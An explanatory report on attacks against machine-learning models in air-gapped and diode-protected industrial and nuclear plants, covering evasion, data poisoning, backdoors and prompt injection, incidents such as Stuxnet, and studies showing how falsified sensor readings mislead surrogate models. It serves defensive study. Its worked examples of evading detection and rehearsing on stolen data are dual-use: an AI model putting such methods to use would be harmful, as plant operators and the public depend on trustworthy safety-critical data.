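# Security of machine-learning models in isolated industrial and nuclear control networks

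## Control networks, data diodes and the learned models used in plants

Power stations, refineries, waterworks and nuclear plants depend on computers that read instruments and drive pumps, valves and breakers. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computing, or information technology (IT). Owners of hazardous plants have long protected OT by isolating it, either by giving it no outside network connection or by using a device that lets data out but not in. Many of them now use, or plan to use, machine learning. A learned model is a program that engineers fit to data instead of writing its rules by hand. It can forecast a temperature, diagnose a failing pump or warn of a cyberattack. An attacker can make its output wrong by falsifying the readings it receives or the records it learned from, without breaking into the computer it runs on.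 So even if isolation and conventional security tools protect the computer, they may not protect the model.

According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), early OT was isolated from other networks, ran proprietary protocols and used specialised hardware. Companies later wanted their business systems to have access to plant data and their engineers to be able to log in remotely, so they began to build OT from standard computers, operating systems and network protocols. These newer systems are much less separated from the outside world, so operators who want isolation now have to build it deliberately. NIST also says that integrity and availability usually come before confidentiality in OT security, and that safety comes before all three.

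### From the sensor to the office

The Purdue model, the usual way to map a plant, sorts equipment into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by distance from the physical process. SANS, a security training organisation, traces the model to work at Purdue University in the early 1990s.

At level 0, for example, a sensor in a pipe turns the temperature of the water leaving a heat exchanger into an electrical signal. At level 1, a controller compares that signal with a set value and opens or closes a cooling valve. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that repeatedly runs one short program. At level 2, the supervisory system for that part of the plant collects the reading and displays it among many others to an operator, who may change the set value. Level 3 serves the whole site and includes the historian, a database that stores measurements with their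 times, so that an engineer can look up how the exchanger behaved last winter. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks of the site and the company, where planners use the archived readings to schedule repairs and order parts.

Each level uses the value it receives from the level below, and only level 0 touches the water. If the sensor drifts, or someone alters the signal at the controller, the same wrong value may appear on the screen, in the archive and in the office.

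Computing power also increases from the controllers up to the business network. In *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025) describe an industrial PLC as having at most 512 megabytes of memory and a single 1-gigahertz processor, and the business network as having no practical limit. A large model will not fit on such a PLC, so it tends to run higher in the network, on data sent up from below.

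### Air gaps, firewalls and diodes

An air-gapped network has no network connection to any other network. Data still has to move in and out, at least for software updates, so people carry it on memory sticks and laptops.

A firewall is a milder measure that sits on the boundary between two networks and passes or blocks traffic according to rules. Traffic can run both ways where the rules permit, and the protection is only as good as the rules and the firewall's own software. NIST recommends placing a buffer network, called a demilitarized zone, between the office and plant networks, with firewalls that stop traffic from passing directly from one to the other. The historian can then send a copy of its data to a server in the buffer, where office staff can read it.

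A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass between two networks in only one direction. It is commonly an optical fibre with a light source on the protected side and a light detector on the other. Because the detector cannot emit light, neither a command from the outer side nor a software fault can reverse the direction. Ordinary network programs are usually designed for a receiver that acknowledges what it gets, which a diode prevents, so diode products include helper software on both sides. One program accepts the plant's data and sends it across without waiting for a reply, and another reassembles it at the far end.

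Nuclear plants use these devices in layers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave an acceptable example in the 2022 draft of its revised guide on reactor cyber security, and NRC (2023) announced the final revision the following February. The draft has five concentric levels. Digital equipment tied to safety and security functions sits in the innermost, Level 4, and data may flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC prefers hardware for these one-way links, with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the less secure one. A coolant temperature reading sent to the office would cross two one-way boundaries before it reached a network where two-way traffic is normal. Some plant systems have no data connection to anything else, and the NRC expects operators to guard those just as carefully. It also does not accept a diode alone as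 adequate protection, because attackers can bypass one through removable media, suppliers and people on site.

Level 4 refers to the office network in the Purdue model but to the plant's most critical systems in the NRC's scheme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) numbers its levels from 1, the strictest protection, to 5, the weakest. According to Dahm and colleagues, it allows no data to enter Level 1.

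The guide with the five levels applies to the large light-water reactors that the United States runs today. NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), issued in March, is separate guidance for plants licensed under newer rules that also cover other reactor technologies.

### What a learned model is

A learned model is a formula, *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), with adjustable numbers *w* called weights. The input *x* might be fifty readings from the historian, and the output *y* might be the predicted temperature of a pump bearing tomorrow. A model may have a few dozen weights or many billions.

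To train a model, engineers collect past cases in which they know both the input *x*ᵢ and the right answer *y*ᵢ. An algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, computes the model's answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, for instance the sum of (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*))² over all the cases. It repeats this until the error stops falling. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model computes answers from new readings, which engineers call inference. The model no longer needs its training data because everything it learned is in the weights, which are stored in a file that someone can copy, move or alter like any other.

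The most common form of *f* today is the neural network, which Dudenhoeffer (2025), in *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector*, describes as layers of connected nodes. Each node combines the signals it receives according to its weights and passes a signal on if the result exceeds a threshold. Older methods remain in use. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of simple comparisons ("is the pressure above this value?"). Dudenhoeffer also separates predictive models, the traditional kind in industry, from generative ones, which produce new text or images. The large language models behind chatbots are generative.

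Two traits of learned models affect their security. First, nobody can read the weights of a large network and find the rule that produced an answer, which makes both errors and sabotage hard to trace. Second, when a plant changes a process or replaces a pump, new readings stop resembling the training data and the model becomes less accurate, which is called drift. Correcting drift requires retraining, so a plant that relies on a model has to keep supplying it with fresh data and installing new versions.

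### Jobs for models, level by level

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which assigns uses of AI to levels of the Purdue model. The guidance covers critical infrastructure in general and mixes established uses with potential ones.

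| Purdue level | Equipment | Part played by learned models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of the readings on which models train |
| 1 | Controllers | Small pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or help to hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Historian and other site-wide systems | Models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators |
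| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and software agents help with workflow; other models search plant and office data together for threats |

Most learned models up to level 3 are predictive. Language models are used mostly at the business levels, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

A wrong answer has more serious consequences in some of these jobs than in others. A surrogate model is a learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. Engineers run the simulation many times and train the model on the results, and the model then gives answers almost at once. They can also train it on a mix of simulated and measured data. ThermalLimits.ai, a product of the US company Blue Wave AI Labs, forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling-water reactor will come to its thermal limits. It was trained on data from past fuel cycles, core simulator outputs and live instrument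 readings. Southern Nuclear (2025), an operator that shared an IAEA award for the work, reports that it reduces forecasting bias by up to 75% compared with traditional methods. A digital twin is a model that is updated with live measurements to match a physical system and used to predict or diagnose that system's state.

Fault diagnosis starts from symptoms and works back to a cause. PRO-AID, a tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, monitors a plant in real time, notifies staff when something seems wrong and explains why. According to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, it pairs language models with automated reasoning, in which engineers encode their knowledge as mathematical logic. Maintenance prediction uses much the same readings to estimate when a part will fail, and a person usually has time to check the estimate before anyone acts on it.

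A learned detector trains on normal plant data and raises an alarm when readings depart from the learned pattern. One common design uses that pattern to compute a reconstruction *x̂* of each set of readings *x*, and raises the alarm if the gap |*x* − *x̂*| exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches subtler attacks but wears operators out with more false alarms.

Models used for control can cause harm most directly, because they send commands to valves or motors without an engineer in between. Independent equipment, called the protection system, shuts the process down when measurements cross fixed limits.

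### Three things an attacker can change

An attacker can make a model *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*) produce a wrong *y* by altering the input *x*, the weights *w*, or the data from which the weights were learned.

An evasion attack changes a trained model's inputs so that its output is wrong, without changing the model's code or weights. A concealment attack is an evasion attack that makes a learned detector report an abnormal process as normal.

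Poisoning corrupts a model's training data, so that training produces bad weights even if no one tampers with the training process. An attacker may also alter the finished model file. Either method can leave a backdoor, or Trojan, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Such a model can pass every acceptance test because the testers do not know the trigger.

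Language models have a weakness of their own, prompt injection, in which the model reads instructions hidden in a text and then follows them.

The difficulty of these attacks depends partly on what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker does not know the internals and has to work from the model's outputs or from a copy the attacker has built.

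Security agencies treat these attacks as additions to the existing list of threats. CISA and its partners single out prompt injection as specific to AI, but stress that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. Case Lackner and Zarka (2026) likewise count data poisoning and adversarial inputs (another name for evasion) as new kinds of attack that arise from how AI systems learn and operate. Their report, *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, drew on a workshop of 20 technical experts.

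### How far use has gone by late 2026

The nuclear industry is cautious about adopting AI, and Case Lackner and Zarka advise it to learn from other critical infrastructure sectors, which are moving faster with AI and networked sensors. Some PLCs on the market can already run small models at level 1. Despite the industry's caution, AI spread quickly through US nuclear plants in 2026. According to *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT relaying reporting by IEEE Spectrum, nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors now have AI tools available for their work processes, and most have started to use them.

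Nuclear plants use AI mostly for paperwork, not to run reactors. The paperwork is extensive because staff must show that they comply with the rules, record incidents and describe how they responded. In August 2026 the US company Atomic Canyon launched an assistant called NIVA for the whole US fleet, after a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two tools, one that answers plain-language questions from regulations and technical reports and one that finds relevant past experience at other plants. The search models behind them were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that NIVA adds proprietary material, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.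 A related product works inside a plant on the station's own procedures and maintenance history. Diablo Canyon in California adopted it in 2024, reportedly becoming the first US nuclear plant with generative AI on site. All these tools depend on text written by many people, which creates an opportunity for prompt injection.

Tools that work with documents are already starting to use plant data too. Nuclearn, a competitor that reports working with more than 65 US companies, launched a product in July 2026 that combines sensor readings from the historian with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help engineers diagnose alarms. Nuclearn (2026) says it is live at several nuclear plants. An engineer still makes the decision, but now also has a model's interpretation of the sensor readings.

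Older predictive models have had less publicity than the document assistants but play a larger part in plant operations. Blue Wave began testing three tools at Constellation's Peach Bottom and Limerick plants in 2022. The sensors inside a reactor core lose accuracy over time, and if too many fail, the reactor must reduce power or shut down as a precaution. In 2023 one of the tools flagged sensors at Limerick 2 as probably out of calibration, and the plant took them offline and kept running. A learned model thus helped decide which instruments a working power reactor would rely on. The next calibration confirmed that the flagged sensors had been reading wrongly, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024). This was a success, but the department does not report how many faulty sensors the tool missed or how many good ones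 it flagged.

Attack detection is at the trial stage, and the most informative trial took place at PUR-1, Purdue University's digital research reactor. Dahm and colleagues kept levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model at the reactor and put level 4 in a separate room, behind security devices such as firewalls and data diodes. They trained and ran all the models at level 4, which they consider the most likely place for them in practice. The experiment centred on the button that trips, or shuts down, the reactor. The eight staged events included a normal trip, a trip that failed because of a malfunction, one that failed because of a cyberattack, false data on one, two or three signals, and floods of network traffic. This produced 14 distinct system states and more than 13.8 million data points, only about 3% of them from abnormal conditions.

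Random forests did best. On most tests they reached an F1 score of 100%, missing no events and raising no false alarms. Adding network data to plant data improved accuracy, but the two streams were hard to collect and synchronise during some attacks. Dahm and colleagues made the generous assumption that no attacker could tamper with the field sensors or the AI system, so the scores measure how well a model recognises an attack on the reactor's data when nobody is trying to fool the model. They call the work a first step and expect wide deployment to be years away.

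Autonomous control of power reactors is still a proposal. The economic case is strongest for small reactors, because the operating crew's wages are spread over far fewer megawatts. A US Department of Energy official has spoken of less than 5% human intervention during normal operations. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that this was part of a concerted effort to take humans out of the loop, and "unheard of" in other safety-critical systems. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of the industry supplier Atomic Canyon, is more cautious than the official and expects people to remain necessary in running plants for the foreseeable future. Yavuz Arik, an energy consultant cited in ANS's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), sees large benefits from AI where the data are known to be accurate, and wants human engineers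 to verify the data.

Using a model for control would also change where it runs. A forecasting model can run in the office on data that came out through a diode, but it cannot send commands back in. A model that controlled a reactor would have to run on the protected side, and every new version would have to be brought in across the boundary.

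## What network isolation guarantees and which routes it leaves open

An air gap guarantees that no message can travel over a network between the protected computers and any others. A remote attacker therefore cannot log in, send a command or watch the results. The guarantee does not cover files on a memory stick, a laptop that a contractor plugs in, or the instruments in the pipes. It also holds only while the gap exists. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued with seven partner agencies in January 2026, gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant, which may appear on no network diagram but is still part of the plant's outer boundary.

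A diode's guarantee is narrower. It covers only the direction of traffic on one link, or as the NCSC puts it, "solely ensures data directionality". What this protects depends on which way the diode points. An outward diode blocks every network command from the office, but it lets plant data out and can't control who reads them afterwards. An inward diode keeps the protected network's data from leaving over the link, but it lets in whatever the other side sends, including harmful files. This arrangement suits an isolated security-monitoring network, which has to take in logs from elsewhere. According to the New Zealand government's security manual from GCSB, a site that needs traffic in both directions needs two separate paths. Each path brings its own risk.

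Neither an air gap nor a diode can check whether data are true. Suppose the water leaving a heat exchanger is at 310 °C and a faulty or falsified sensor gives 295 °C. The diode works correctly and delivers the false reading to the office. In its advice on emergencies, NCSC notes that a site under attack may cut its other connections and keep its diode links running, but may then have to check that the values coming through lie in the expected range. A range check would catch a reading of 900 °C but would pass 295 °C. Separate equipment has to establish whether content can be trusted. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises newer British guidance, which describes a sequence of functions for building confidence in data as they move between zones.

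The guarantee also covers only the link, not the computers at either end. Monta Elkins, a researcher at the security company FoxGuard Solutions, built a diode for a miniature nuclear plant and got around it by infecting the computers on both sides, which then communicated by radio. Two makers of commercial diodes told Archer News, in *Trying to break the “unbreakable”*, that their more complex products are not vulnerable, and a third said it had designed for such an attack. Elkins still recommends diodes. Air gaps have a similar weakness. Guri (2020) showed in *POWER-SUPPLaY* that malware can leak data from a computer with no network connection. In both experiments, the attacker first needed another way to infect the computers.

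### The argument that isolated plants overlook their models

A 2023 preprint applies this reasoning to learned models in nuclear plants. It argues that isolation, diodes, guards, employee screening, antivirus software and supplier checks protect the private networks near US reactor cores well against traditional threats such as malware and ransomware, but that plant operators may overlook the models running inside those networks. These models use sensor data from the secure network to make important decisions. An attacker could alter a model's inputs to cause wrong outputs, plant a backdoor in it, or corrupt it before it reaches the plant. According to the preprint, ordinary virus scanners do not check for any of these attacks, and no established framework exists for scanning and monitoring models in nuclear plants.

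The point about scanners is sound. Scanners look for malicious code or suspicious program behavior, while a false temperature reading contains no code and a tampered weight is one number among thousands or millions. But the preprint does not test its argument. It reports no attack on a model in an isolated network and does not work out how each kind of attack would get in. Some of the measures it lists could help. Supplier checks might catch a corrupted model, and staff screening makes it harder to place an accomplice. The preprint also criticizes the lack of guidance, but CISA and its partners have since published principles for AI in control networks. The suspicion raised in the preprint is reasonable, though how far it is justified depends on where a plant puts its model and what has to reach the model there.

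### Routes that need no network

OPSWAT, a security vendor, notes that nuclear sites commonly have several air-gapped zones, and staff need portable media to carry data even between them. NCSC uses "contamination" to mean malicious code, compromised data or unsafe settings that enter on infected devices or in software updates. Insiders can open the same routes, either deliberately or because someone has deceived them. Guri lists both kinds of insider, along with the supply chain, as ways across an air gap.

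Physical sensors are also a route, since someone can tamper with an instrument or its wiring without touching the network boundary. Human decisions are another route, and one that is easier to forget. If an operator changes a setpoint relying on a wrong forecast, the forecast's error affects the plant through that decision.

Memory sticks, updates and laptops carry files, which a plant can scan. Sensors and decisions bring in only numbers and judgements, so there is no file to scan. Staff who take "isolated" to mean "nothing gets in" are likely to miss these two routes, which matter most for a model because it turns numbers into advice. The number of routes may also be growing. VCDNP (2026), a paper from a research centre in Vienna, argues that networked industrial sensors bring new technical, supply-chain and physical weaknesses into nuclear plants.

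### Four places to put a model

| Placement | What isolation stops | What still crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, fixed after installation | Remote questions to the model; remote changes to its inputs or weights | The original model file; sensor readings; people with access to the machine |
| Inside, retrained on plant data | The same | The same, plus every record used for retraining |
| Outside, fed through a diode, with people carrying advice back | Network commands from the model to the plant | False readings on the way out; human decisions on the way in |
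| Outside, with a return connection | Only what the filters on that connection reject | False readings on the way out; the model's own output on the way in |

Network isolation most benefits a fixed model that runs inside the boundary. Its weights do not change after installation, so false records that accumulate in the historian cannot alter it. An outsider cannot send it thousands of trial inputs to learn how it responds. The remaining routes of attack are the model file, when the plant imports it, and the readings the model receives every day.

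An attacker who can physically reach an isolated computer can also tamper with its models or data. In *Our models matter*, Yockey (2023) used a laboratory test bed that imitates a reactor to study attacks on digital twins that steer an autonomous control system. The test bed was air-gapped, so the attacker needed physical access. Yockey observed that most models are stored unencrypted on the local disk, which makes them easy to alter. Achieving a particular effect is much harder, because the attacker has to know the model's structure in detail, cannot easily test the change beforehand, and may cause something quite different from what was intended. Tampering with the data may therefore be easier than tampering with the model.

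Because of drift, the plant must eventually either import a new version of the model or retrain the old one on site.

Retraining inside the boundary avoids importing a finished model, but it lets an attacker who can alter the plant's archived data corrupt the model's weights. In Yockey's experiment, the control system trained its twins on 70 variables from a database, and the attack corrupted that data. After training on the corrupted records, one twin's average error in live forecasting rose from 0.0138 to 7.170, an increase of roughly 500 times. It greatly overestimated the flow of water to the steam generator, so a controller relying on it would have shut the feedwater valve completely to correct an excess that did not exist. Yockey counts the need for retraining among the factors that make this attack less likely, because the false records would not have affected a model that was never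 retrained. Each retraining also gives the operator a chance to inspect the records, keep the previous model and compare it with the new one.

Network isolation does not prevent data corruption, because the data never leave the protected side. It does limit the source of the corruption to an insider, a contractor, or malware that one of them carried in.

A model placed outside the control networks can work from a copy of the plant's data. *Securing The Digital Nuclear Generation Perimeter*, a case study by Waterfall Security, which makes one-way gateways, describes the usual arrangement at a nuclear plant. Gateways between the control networks and the business network copy the plant's data archive outwards, and office users work with the copy as if it were the original. Engineers can update a model that reads this copy without bringing anything into the plant. An intruder who takes over the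 model cannot use it to operate plant equipment, because the gateways carry data only outwards.

However, the diode does not protect the model, which now has only the security of an office system. Someone who breaks into the business network may be able to query the model repeatedly, copy it, alter its weights or change the archived readings it uses. The diode does stop the model from sending data to the plant, but staff can still act on the model's output. At Limerick 2, staff took sensors offline after a model had flagged them, and their decision let the model affect the plant by a route that a diode would not have blocked.

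A person who reviews a model's advice adds more safety when they can check it against other information. An engineer who compares the model's forecast with an independent gauge, a manual calculation or last year's records has a real chance of catching a false one, but an engineer who has only the model's screen and many other tasks has little chance. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it, and can lose the skill to run equipment without it. The time a person takes to act also gives them a chance to notice bad advice, though they may have weeks to do so when planning next month's maintenance and far less time when a valve needs adjusting now.

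Once the outside model has a return connection, little isolation remains. A plant can narrow the connection by passing traffic through an intermediate server, opening the link only when needed, and rejecting any message that lacks the expected form or contains a value outside set limits. These measures block malformed and extreme commands, but a plausible wrong command from a compromised model would pass every check. Using two diodes, one in each direction, does not restore the guarantee either. The NCSC calls that arrangement an anti-pattern, a design to avoid, when software on the trusted side has to process the untrusted content and manage the exchange. It also advises that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over plant equipment, which would rule out this placement for most models.

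New reactor designs are creating pressure for a return connection into the isolated network. NDTV, reporting on the IAEA's concerns in June 2026, noted that small modular reactors are more automated than classical plants and that some could run remotely. A remote control room needs that connection to send commands to the plant, whether or not it uses a machine-learning model.

### Three incidents

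Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's office for coordinating safety and security, confirmed to NDTV that nuclear facilities have been hacked. None of the three best-known cases is known to have involved a machine-learning model, but they are still the best evidence of what isolation does when a person or malware gets close to an isolated network.

Stuxnet is the clearest case of malware crossing an air gap to do physical damage. It manipulated the industrial controllers of the centrifuges, the machines that separate uranium isotopes, at the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, by the German control-system specialist Langner (2013), reconstructs how it got in. The attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security and legitimate access to the plant, instead of attacking the plant's defences directly. The contractors then carried the malware in on laptops and USB sticks.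 An early version had to be installed by hand or opened from an infected project file, while a later one could copy itself between computers on trusted networks. The contractors also spread the malware to their other clients, in some cases perhaps into other air-gapped networks, and it eventually infected about 100,000 computers worldwide.

Once inside, the early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges. The control program, the operators' screens and any alarm software received the recording. A learned model fed from the same controller would also have received it, and would have based its predictions on the recorded values instead of the actual state of the centrifuges. The air gap offered no protection at that stage because the false data originated inside the isolated network. The later version, which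 attacked the centrifuges' speed, did not replay recorded values, although many accounts say it did.

Langner's analysis of Stuxnet contains good evidence that isolation made the attack harder. His conclusion that recommending air gaps, antivirus software and patches in response shows a failure to understand the attack therefore goes too far on air gaps. The attackers had to write software that could find its target, time its attack and run without supervision. They needed very detailed knowledge of the plant, and Langner infers that they must have tested their work on a full replica with real uranium gas. Even a small change in the plant's configuration could have made the early version useless, and Iran did make such changes over time. The attackers also could not recall the malware, because it had no means of switching itself off on an infected controller.

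In April 2016 RWE, the operator of the German nuclear plant Gundremmingen, disclosed that it had found malware at the plant's B unit, including two widespread Windows programs, Ramnit and Conficker. Reuters' *German nuclear plant infected with computer viruses, operator says* (2016) reports that these two programs were on a computer system retrofitted in 2008 with software for displaying data from the equipment that moves fuel rods. Staff also found malware on 18 removable drives, mostly USB sticks, used with office computers that were separate from the systems that run the plant. ITPro's *German nuclear power plant finds malware on its systems* adds that nobody knew how the malware had got in.

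Ramnit steals files and gives attackers remote access, so it is of little use on a computer with no route to the internet. RWE gave this isolation as the reason the infection did not appear to threaten operations. Isolation did not keep the malware out, but it probably made it harmless. That protection depends on the malware needing instructions from outside. It would not have worked against a program like Stuxnet, which carried its instructions with it, or against a model with a backdoor, which needs only its trigger to appear in the readings. The Gundremmingen infection also suggests that getting in can be easy, since common malware that nobody is known to have aimed at the plant reached a system connected with fuel handling.

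At Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear plant, the isolation between the office and plant networks seems to have worked. India's computer emergency response team noticed malware on 4 September 2019 and told the plant's operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India. The public learned of it only on 30 October, a day after the plant had played down reports of an attack. According to the operator's statement, carried by Rediff (2019), the infected computer belonged to a user on the internet-connected administrative network. That network was isolated from the critical internal one, and investigators found the plant systems unaffected. The malware, Dtrack, is used to spy and collect data rather than to cause immediate damage.

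A few days later the plant declared that its critical systems were "air-gapped and impossible to hack" (Morgan Lewis, *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack*, 2019). The air gap may well explain why the reactors kept running normally, but isolation does not make a system impossible to hack, as Natanz had shown years before. The evidence that the air gap held comes from the operator and its parent department, which had reason to reassure people.

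The network separation that protected the reactors at Kudankulam would not have protected a machine-learning model that runs on exported data. A plant would put such a model on the administrative network, which was the one infected. Spyware there could have copied the model and its input data without infecting any control system.

### What isolation costs an attacker

Isolation stops most potential attackers, because nearly everyone who breaks into computers does so remotely. An attacker cannot reach an air-gapped model without an accomplice, an infected supplier or a way into the building.

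Isolation also makes it harder for the remaining attackers to practise. A black-box attacker normally learns by changing the input a little, looking at the output and trying again, perhaps thousands of times in an afternoon on a public web service. In an isolated plant, the attacker may get no output back, and each attempt may need another visit, another infected laptop or another falsified instrument, any of which can expose the operation.

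An attacker can get round this by practising elsewhere, and the data a plant sends out through a diode can help them do it. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place for AI creates a risk, because attackers can use the data to plan a more precisely targeted effect on the plant. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that advanced attackers could reduce the number of failed attempts by training a model of the industrial process. CSET expects this to make good attackers better but do little for the less skilled. An attacker who steals a few years of archived readings from an office server could train such a model and rehearse on it with no risk of discovery. The plant would still have its one-way link, but it would have lost much of the protection that came from the attacker's ignorance.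 A company that exports data for a model should therefore guard the exported copy as part of the plant's defences, not as ordinary office data.

Some attackers can rehearse less thoroughly than Stuxnet's developers did. Langner points out that power stations and chemical plants use standard control equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an attacker who accepts less reliable results could try the same method on many sites. Shared models may come to create the same risk. If one supplier sells the same diagnostic model to thirty plants, an attacker who obtains a copy from the least secure plant can study it at leisure and prepare attacks on the other twenty-nine.

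As of December 2026, no attack on a learned model inside a control network is publicly known. In the closest recent incident, the intruder used AI rather than attacking it. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* describes how Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated an intruder with no background in industrial control who used Anthropic's Claude to look for a way into a utility's control systems. Every login attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the control network had been breached.

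The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because few models run inside control networks so far and publicly recorded attacks with any physical effect are rare. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counted 57 such attacks in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 the year before. An attack on a model would also be easy to miss, since from the control room its effects look much like those of model drift or a bad sensor. An engineer who recalibrates the sensor and retrains the model may never learn the cause.

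## False sensor readings that make a model predict wrongly

Neither a data diode nor a learned model can check whether a reading is true, so an attacker who controls some of a model's inputs can influence its output. Early research on evasion attacks mostly studied image classifiers, where the attacker changes pixels until the category changes. Many plant models instead output a number, such as a temperature or a remaining lifetime, so an attack's success depends on how far it shifts that number. Their inputs are also physical quantities, so the attacker must avoid impossible values, such as a negative absolute pressure or a flow beyond the pump's capacity, which would reveal the attack.

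### The attacker's problem

Let *f* be the model, *x* the true readings and *x′* the altered ones. The attacker looks for the *x′* that maximises

‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖

while changing at most *k* readings and keeping each changed reading between a lower limit *a*ᵢ and an upper limit *b*ᵢ. The double bars mean the size of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The fraction is therefore the relative change in the model's output, and a value of 0.3 means 30%. The limits keep the false readings believable. The cap *k* reflects the attacker's costs, since each extra reading may mean another instrument to tamper with.

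If a model outputs a diagnosis, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the sensor readings that produces a wrong diagnosis. It is harder to produce a particular wrong diagnosis than any wrong one.

A small invented example shows how little the attacker may need. Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a metal wall, in °C, from four sensors:

*T* = 300 + 2*z*₁ − 3*z*₂ + *z*₃ + 20*z*₄

Each *z* is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a reading is above or below its usual average. The common z-score test raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from its average. In one example, the four z-scores are 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 1.0, and the model correctly predicts 321.7 °C. An attacker then changes the fourth to −1.0, an ordinary value for that sensor, so the test raises no alarm and the prediction falls to 281.7 °C. If the wall's limit is 315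 °C, the operator sees a temperature 33.3 °C below the limit when the wall is actually 6.7 °C above it.

A z-score test on the output would not help either, because it detects only unusual values. If the four readings vary independently, the prediction has a standard deviation of about 20 °C, so 281.7 °C is less than one standard deviation below average. The attacker had to choose the right sensor, though, because the same change to the third sensor's reading would have moved the prediction by only 2 °C.

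The model in this example may have no fault. If the wall temperature does depend so strongly on the fourth quantity, a perfect physics simulation would also have given 281.7 °C for the false reading. But if sensors 3 and 4 rose and fell together throughout the training data, weights of 1 and 20 would fit that data exactly as well as weights of 16 and 5, because both pairs add up to 21, and training could produce either pair. If the fourth sensor's true weight is 5 but the model learned 20, the false reading shifts a correct simulation's prediction by 10 °C and the model's by 40 °C. The extra 30 °C is the model's own error, and testing on ordinary data would never reveal it.

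### Four models of a heat exchanger

The most detailed experiment on nuclear-style models follows this formula closely. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on surrogate models of a simulated heat exchanger, of a type that engineers study for advanced reactors. The full simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes per case, while the surrogates take about two milliseconds. The team ran 1,546 simulations, trained the models on 1,236 and tested them on the other 310.

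Each case has 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points along the channel. The output is the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 mesh points, or 15,908 numbers. The surrogates are neural operators, networks that turn a set of conditions, such as a heating profile, into a whole field, such as the pressure everywhere in the channel. Roy and colleagues compared four designs: MIMONet, NOMAD, S-DeepONet and POD-DeepONet. Their normal errors on the test cases were between 1.3% and 1.5%, so ordinary validation would have given no reason to prefer any of them.

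To find damaging changes, the team used differential evolution, a search method that needs the model's outputs but not its weights. It starts with random candidate changes, each specifying which inputs to alter and their new values. It runs the model on every candidate, favours those that move the output most, combines them into new candidates and repeats. The team kept each new value within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. One attack took about two minutes on a graphics processor, and the published settings allow up to about 6,000 runs of the model for a change to one input and 60,000 for a change to ten. If a plant isolates its model, an outsider can't do these runs without a copy of it.

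The team attacked all 310 test cases with one, three, five and ten altered inputs. The table gives the share of cases in which the output moved by more than 30% or 40%.

| Model | One input, over 30% | Three inputs, over 30% | Ten inputs, over 30% | Ten inputs, over 40% | Largest error in any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 0% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 17.1% | 47.7% |
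| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 0% | 37.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 62.8% |

Altering one of the 102 inputs moved the output by more than 10% in at least 87% of cases for each of the four models. This is serious, but less dramatic than the claim in the paper's abstract that changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raises the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. The detailed results do not support that claim. Fewer than 1% of 102 inputs means one input, and changing one input did not raise any model's error to 40% in any test case. The figures of 37% and 63% are the largest errors for the most and the least resistant model across all the attacks, including those on ten inputs. MIMONet and POD-DeepONet never reached 40%, however many inputs the search changed.

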